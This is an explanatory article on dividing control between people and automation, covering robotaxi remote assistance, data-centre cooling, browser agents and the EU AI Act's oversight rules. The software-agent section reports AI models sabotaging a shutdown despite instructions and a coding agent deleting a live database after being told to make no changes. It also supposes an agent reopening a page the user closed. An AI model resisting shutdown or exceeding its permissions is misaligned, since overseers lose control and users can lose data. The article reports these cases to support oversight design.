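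Delay is much more serious when a person steers remotely, because the person is then part of a fast control loop and every correction arrives late.

#### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

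The incident seems unlikely to have been caused by a slow connection or the lack of a US licence, the possibilities Markey's office asks about. The assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 ms, and the bus was standing still with its lights flashing. The incident gives more reason to doubt the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it sends a question because its own reading is uncertain, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer.

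A calculation with invented figures shows how a designer could handle this. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that the signals are active at 70 per cent, and assistants give the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) = 0.045

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should wait whenever the chance that the bus is loading is above about 1 per cent, so it should wait at 4.5 per cent. It could ask a second assistant, whose "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.1 per cent if the two assistants' mistakes were independent. They might not be if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

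On 6 November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for the update the month before. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the new software.

Remote advice also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If the software misreads a line of cones with high confidence, the car may drive into a closed lane without requesting advice. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars and stopped freeway trips while it worked on a solution.

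#### When many cars need help at once

In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a surge of requests created a backlog, and that delayed answers added to the congestion.

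A queue like this grows quickly. If 20 assistants each need 20 seconds per question, together they answer 60 a minute. If the cars send 80 a minute, 200 questions are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that joins the queue then waits more than three minutes. A test with one car and one assistant would not reveal this delay.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to move some of them before others can leave. An assistant who treats each car as independent may therefore struggle. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means people check fewer crossings.

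#### When advice is not enough

Tesla lets remote staff drive a car as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits their speed to 10 miles per hour. Electrek (2026) describes two crashes that happened after a safety monitor in the car had requested help. In July 2025 the remote operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Both crashes happened in Austin with no passengers aboard, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla also listed a remote driver in its report of a third crash, in Houston.

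The speed limit probably reduced the damage, but it did not prevent the collisions. A better division would let the operator steer while automatic braking stayed on. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared can stop from 9 miles per hour in about 1.3 metres, so this could work if the sensors detected the obstacle. The operator would also need a way to override false detections, since one may have caused the car to stop in the first place.

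Sometimes a person on the scene has to take over completely. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car. He then needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automation and drive it to a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Cars that rely on remote advice therefore need a backup that lets a stranger take full control quickly.

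### Cooling plants

A cooling plant is closer to the lunar module. A data centre or large building has chillers that make cold water, pumps that circulate it and towers that release the heat outdoors. Conventional control loops hold the temperatures and flows, and a learned model can supply their setpoints. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes how Google's system worked:

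1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use.
3. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that also met the operators' safety limits, and avoided actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence.
4. The data centre's own control system checked the settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

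The operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its conventional rules. This took all control away from the model, but the operators did not have to work the valves and pumps by hand.

Reported savings vary widely:

| System | Who applied the settings | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2016 | Staff, on the model's recommendation | Up to 40% of cooling energy |
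| Google data centres, 2018 | Software | 12% at first, about 30% after some months |
| Two commercial sites, 2022 | Software | About 9% and 13% |

The last row comes from Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a report on trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane. The savings depend on how efficient the plant was before, so Google's figures are not a reliable guide to savings elsewhere. The figures also cover only cooling energy. If cooling uses 10 per cent of a site's electricity, a 30 per cent saving cuts total use by 3 per cent.

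#### Taking back one setting

An operator may want to control only the water temperature and leave the pumps and towers to the model. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, allows this. Each output that accepts commands can have 16 priority levels, and it follows the command at the lowest-numbered level. Level 8 is for a human operator, and levels 1 and 2 are for life safety.

Suppose the model commands water at 10 °C at level 12, and an operator enters 7 °C at level 8. The plant makes water at 7 °C. The model's command stays in the list but has no effect, and the model keeps controlling everything else. When the operator clears level 8, the old command takes effect and the setpoint jumps three degrees, unless the software moves it gradually.

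The model also has to receive the operator's setting as an input. Otherwise it will choose pump speeds for water at 10 °C. If there are three settings with ten possible values each, the software normally compares 1,000 combinations, but it compares only 100 when the operator fixes the temperature at 7 °C. The designer can restrict the search this way without changing the network, because the network only predicts the effects of settings and the search chooses among them separately.

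### Software agents

A software agent uses a language model to choose and carry out steps on a computer, such as searching websites, filling in forms and editing files. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, shows the main ways to divide this work between a person and the agent (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025).

| What the person does | What the person controls | What the agent keeps |
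|---|---|---|
| Edits the plan before or during the work | The steps and their order | Carrying out the steps |
| Takes over the browser | Clicking and typing, for as long as needed | The plan and the later steps |
| Approves or rejects an action | Whether a risky step goes ahead | The steps that need no approval |

Someone booking a trip with a software agent might remove one airline from the plan, let the agent compare flights, take over to enter a password and then approve the payment. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, had a similar takeover mode. It took no screenshots while the user was typing, to protect passwords and card details.

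That protection makes it harder for the agent to take back control, because it has to infer what the user changed by looking at the page afterwards. If the user also moved the flight from Monday to Tuesday, the agent may treat Tuesday as an error and change it back. The choice between keeping the user's change and restoring the agent's plan is the same as the choice between "set" and "resume" on cruise control. The agent should show the user how the page differs from its plan and ask which version to keep before it continues.

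#### Do people improve the results?

Microsoft tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and reasoning. The agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly on its own and 51.9 per cent with help from a simulated user, a language model given extra information about the tasks. It asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. A real user might know less, be busy or fail to notice a mistake, so the improvement with real users could be smaller.

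In *CowPilot*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension with real people. Its agent suggested each next step, and the user could let that step proceed, reject it or act instead. On tasks from five common websites, people and the agent together succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and the people carried out only 15.2 per cent of the steps. This is encouraging for partial handover, but the test was small, and a person who watches every suggestion is still working while the agent carries out the other steps.

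Editing a plan is less tiring, but people may miss its mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. Involving the user could help, but people easily misplaced their trust when a plan looked plausible. Tests should therefore include plans with convincing mistakes.

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions has a similar weakness. If an agent takes 200 actions and asks about every one, a person who spends five seconds on each needs almost 17 minutes and may stop reading. If it asks only about the four actions that would be hard to undo, the person needs 20 seconds and has more reason to look carefully. But the designer has to identify those four correctly, and an action that is harmless in one folder, such as deleting a file, may do serious damage in another.

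### What a learned model changes

Apollo's throttle loop could change only the thrust, not the landing site or how the stick worked. Learned models can make it harder to divide control between a person and automation.

#### There may be no internal boundary

Suppose a single network turns camera images into both a steering angle and an acceleration. A person can still take the steering wheel, because the car has a separate actuator for it. But the network learned to choose speeds that suited its own steering. The sideways acceleration in a bend is:

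*a* = *v*² / *r*

If the network plans a curve with a radius of 100 metres at 20 metres per second, the sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared. If the person steers more sharply at the same speed, with a radius of 50 metres, the acceleration doubles to 8, which is near the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. Drivers generally know that cruise control would not slow down either, but a driver who has seen the learned system slow for every bend may expect it to slow for this one too.

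Partial control is also harder to test when the automation is a neural network. An engineer can calculate the gains of a conventional plant and check its integrity, but a network may respond differently to the same steering movement from one street to the next. Tests have to cover many situations in which the person controls one part, including some that were rare in the network's training data.

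The designer can train the model to accept a person's command. Nobody can tell a network trained only to imitate drivers which way to turn at a junction. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2018) addressed this by adding a command such as "turn left" to the training data. The network learned to follow the command while still controlling the steering and speed. The team tested this in a simulator and on a one-fifth-scale truck. A designer could similarly train a speed controller with the driver's actual steering as an input. The boundary between the driver's control and the model's would then be learned, so it would still need testing.

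#### An agent may work around the change

A software agent has a goal and can choose a new way to reach it. If a user closes a web page because the purchase was a mistake, the agent may reopen the page to finish the task. This can happen if the agent treats the closed page as an obstacle instead of a new instruction, even if it has no wish to resist the user.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave AI models simple tasks and then warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, even when instructed not to interfere, and in one arrangement a model did so up to 97 per cent of the time. These were artificial tests of 2025 models, so that figure does not predict how often a current product would do the same. But they show that a person cannot reliably keep part of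 the control by instruction alone.

### Dividing by permission or by task

The operating system, browser or company account can enforce a stronger boundary from outside the model by blocking an action regardless of the model's output. The agent might have permission to read a calendar but not change it, or to fill a shopping basket but not pay.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, an agent working on the development copy has no access to customers' data, even if it doesn't follow an instruction.

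However, an agent with no access to an email program may still be able to send a message through a website. This is a kind of coupling, and the designer can look for it by listing every way the agent could cause an effect, instead of listing every tool. For the person to control outgoing messages, the block has to cover the email program, webmail, contact forms and any script the agent can write and run.

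Dividing by task is simpler for the user. The agent might find hotels, the person choose one and pay, and the agent then add the booking to a calendar. Each side finishes before the other begins, so they rarely act on the same thing at once. But a mistake in one task can carry over into the next. If the agent leaves the best hotel off its list, the person's control of the final choice does not help.

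Of the replies, permissions are the best protection against serious harm because they work even when the model does not follow instructions. They are less useful for directing the work, since they can stop an agent from paying for a flight but cannot make it look for the one the user wanted. A good design uses permissions for actions that could do lasting damage and an editable plan for the rest.

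### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
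- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The article does not require partial handover. Overriding one output can count as partial handover if the system accepts the change and continues with the rest. Stopping the system is closer to a full shutdown, and the designer still has to define a safe halt. A robotaxi that halts in front of an ambulance has stopped in an unsafe place. An agent that stops halfway through moving files may leave some in each folder, so it should finish or undo the current step before stopping.

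The rules would apply differently to the three kinds of system. Cars fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle approval laws, which are to take the Act's requirements into account. Software that controls cooling could count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. A general browser agent usually would not be high-risk, but one that an employer used to filter job applications could be.

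The high-risk duties have not started. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and the later date to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.
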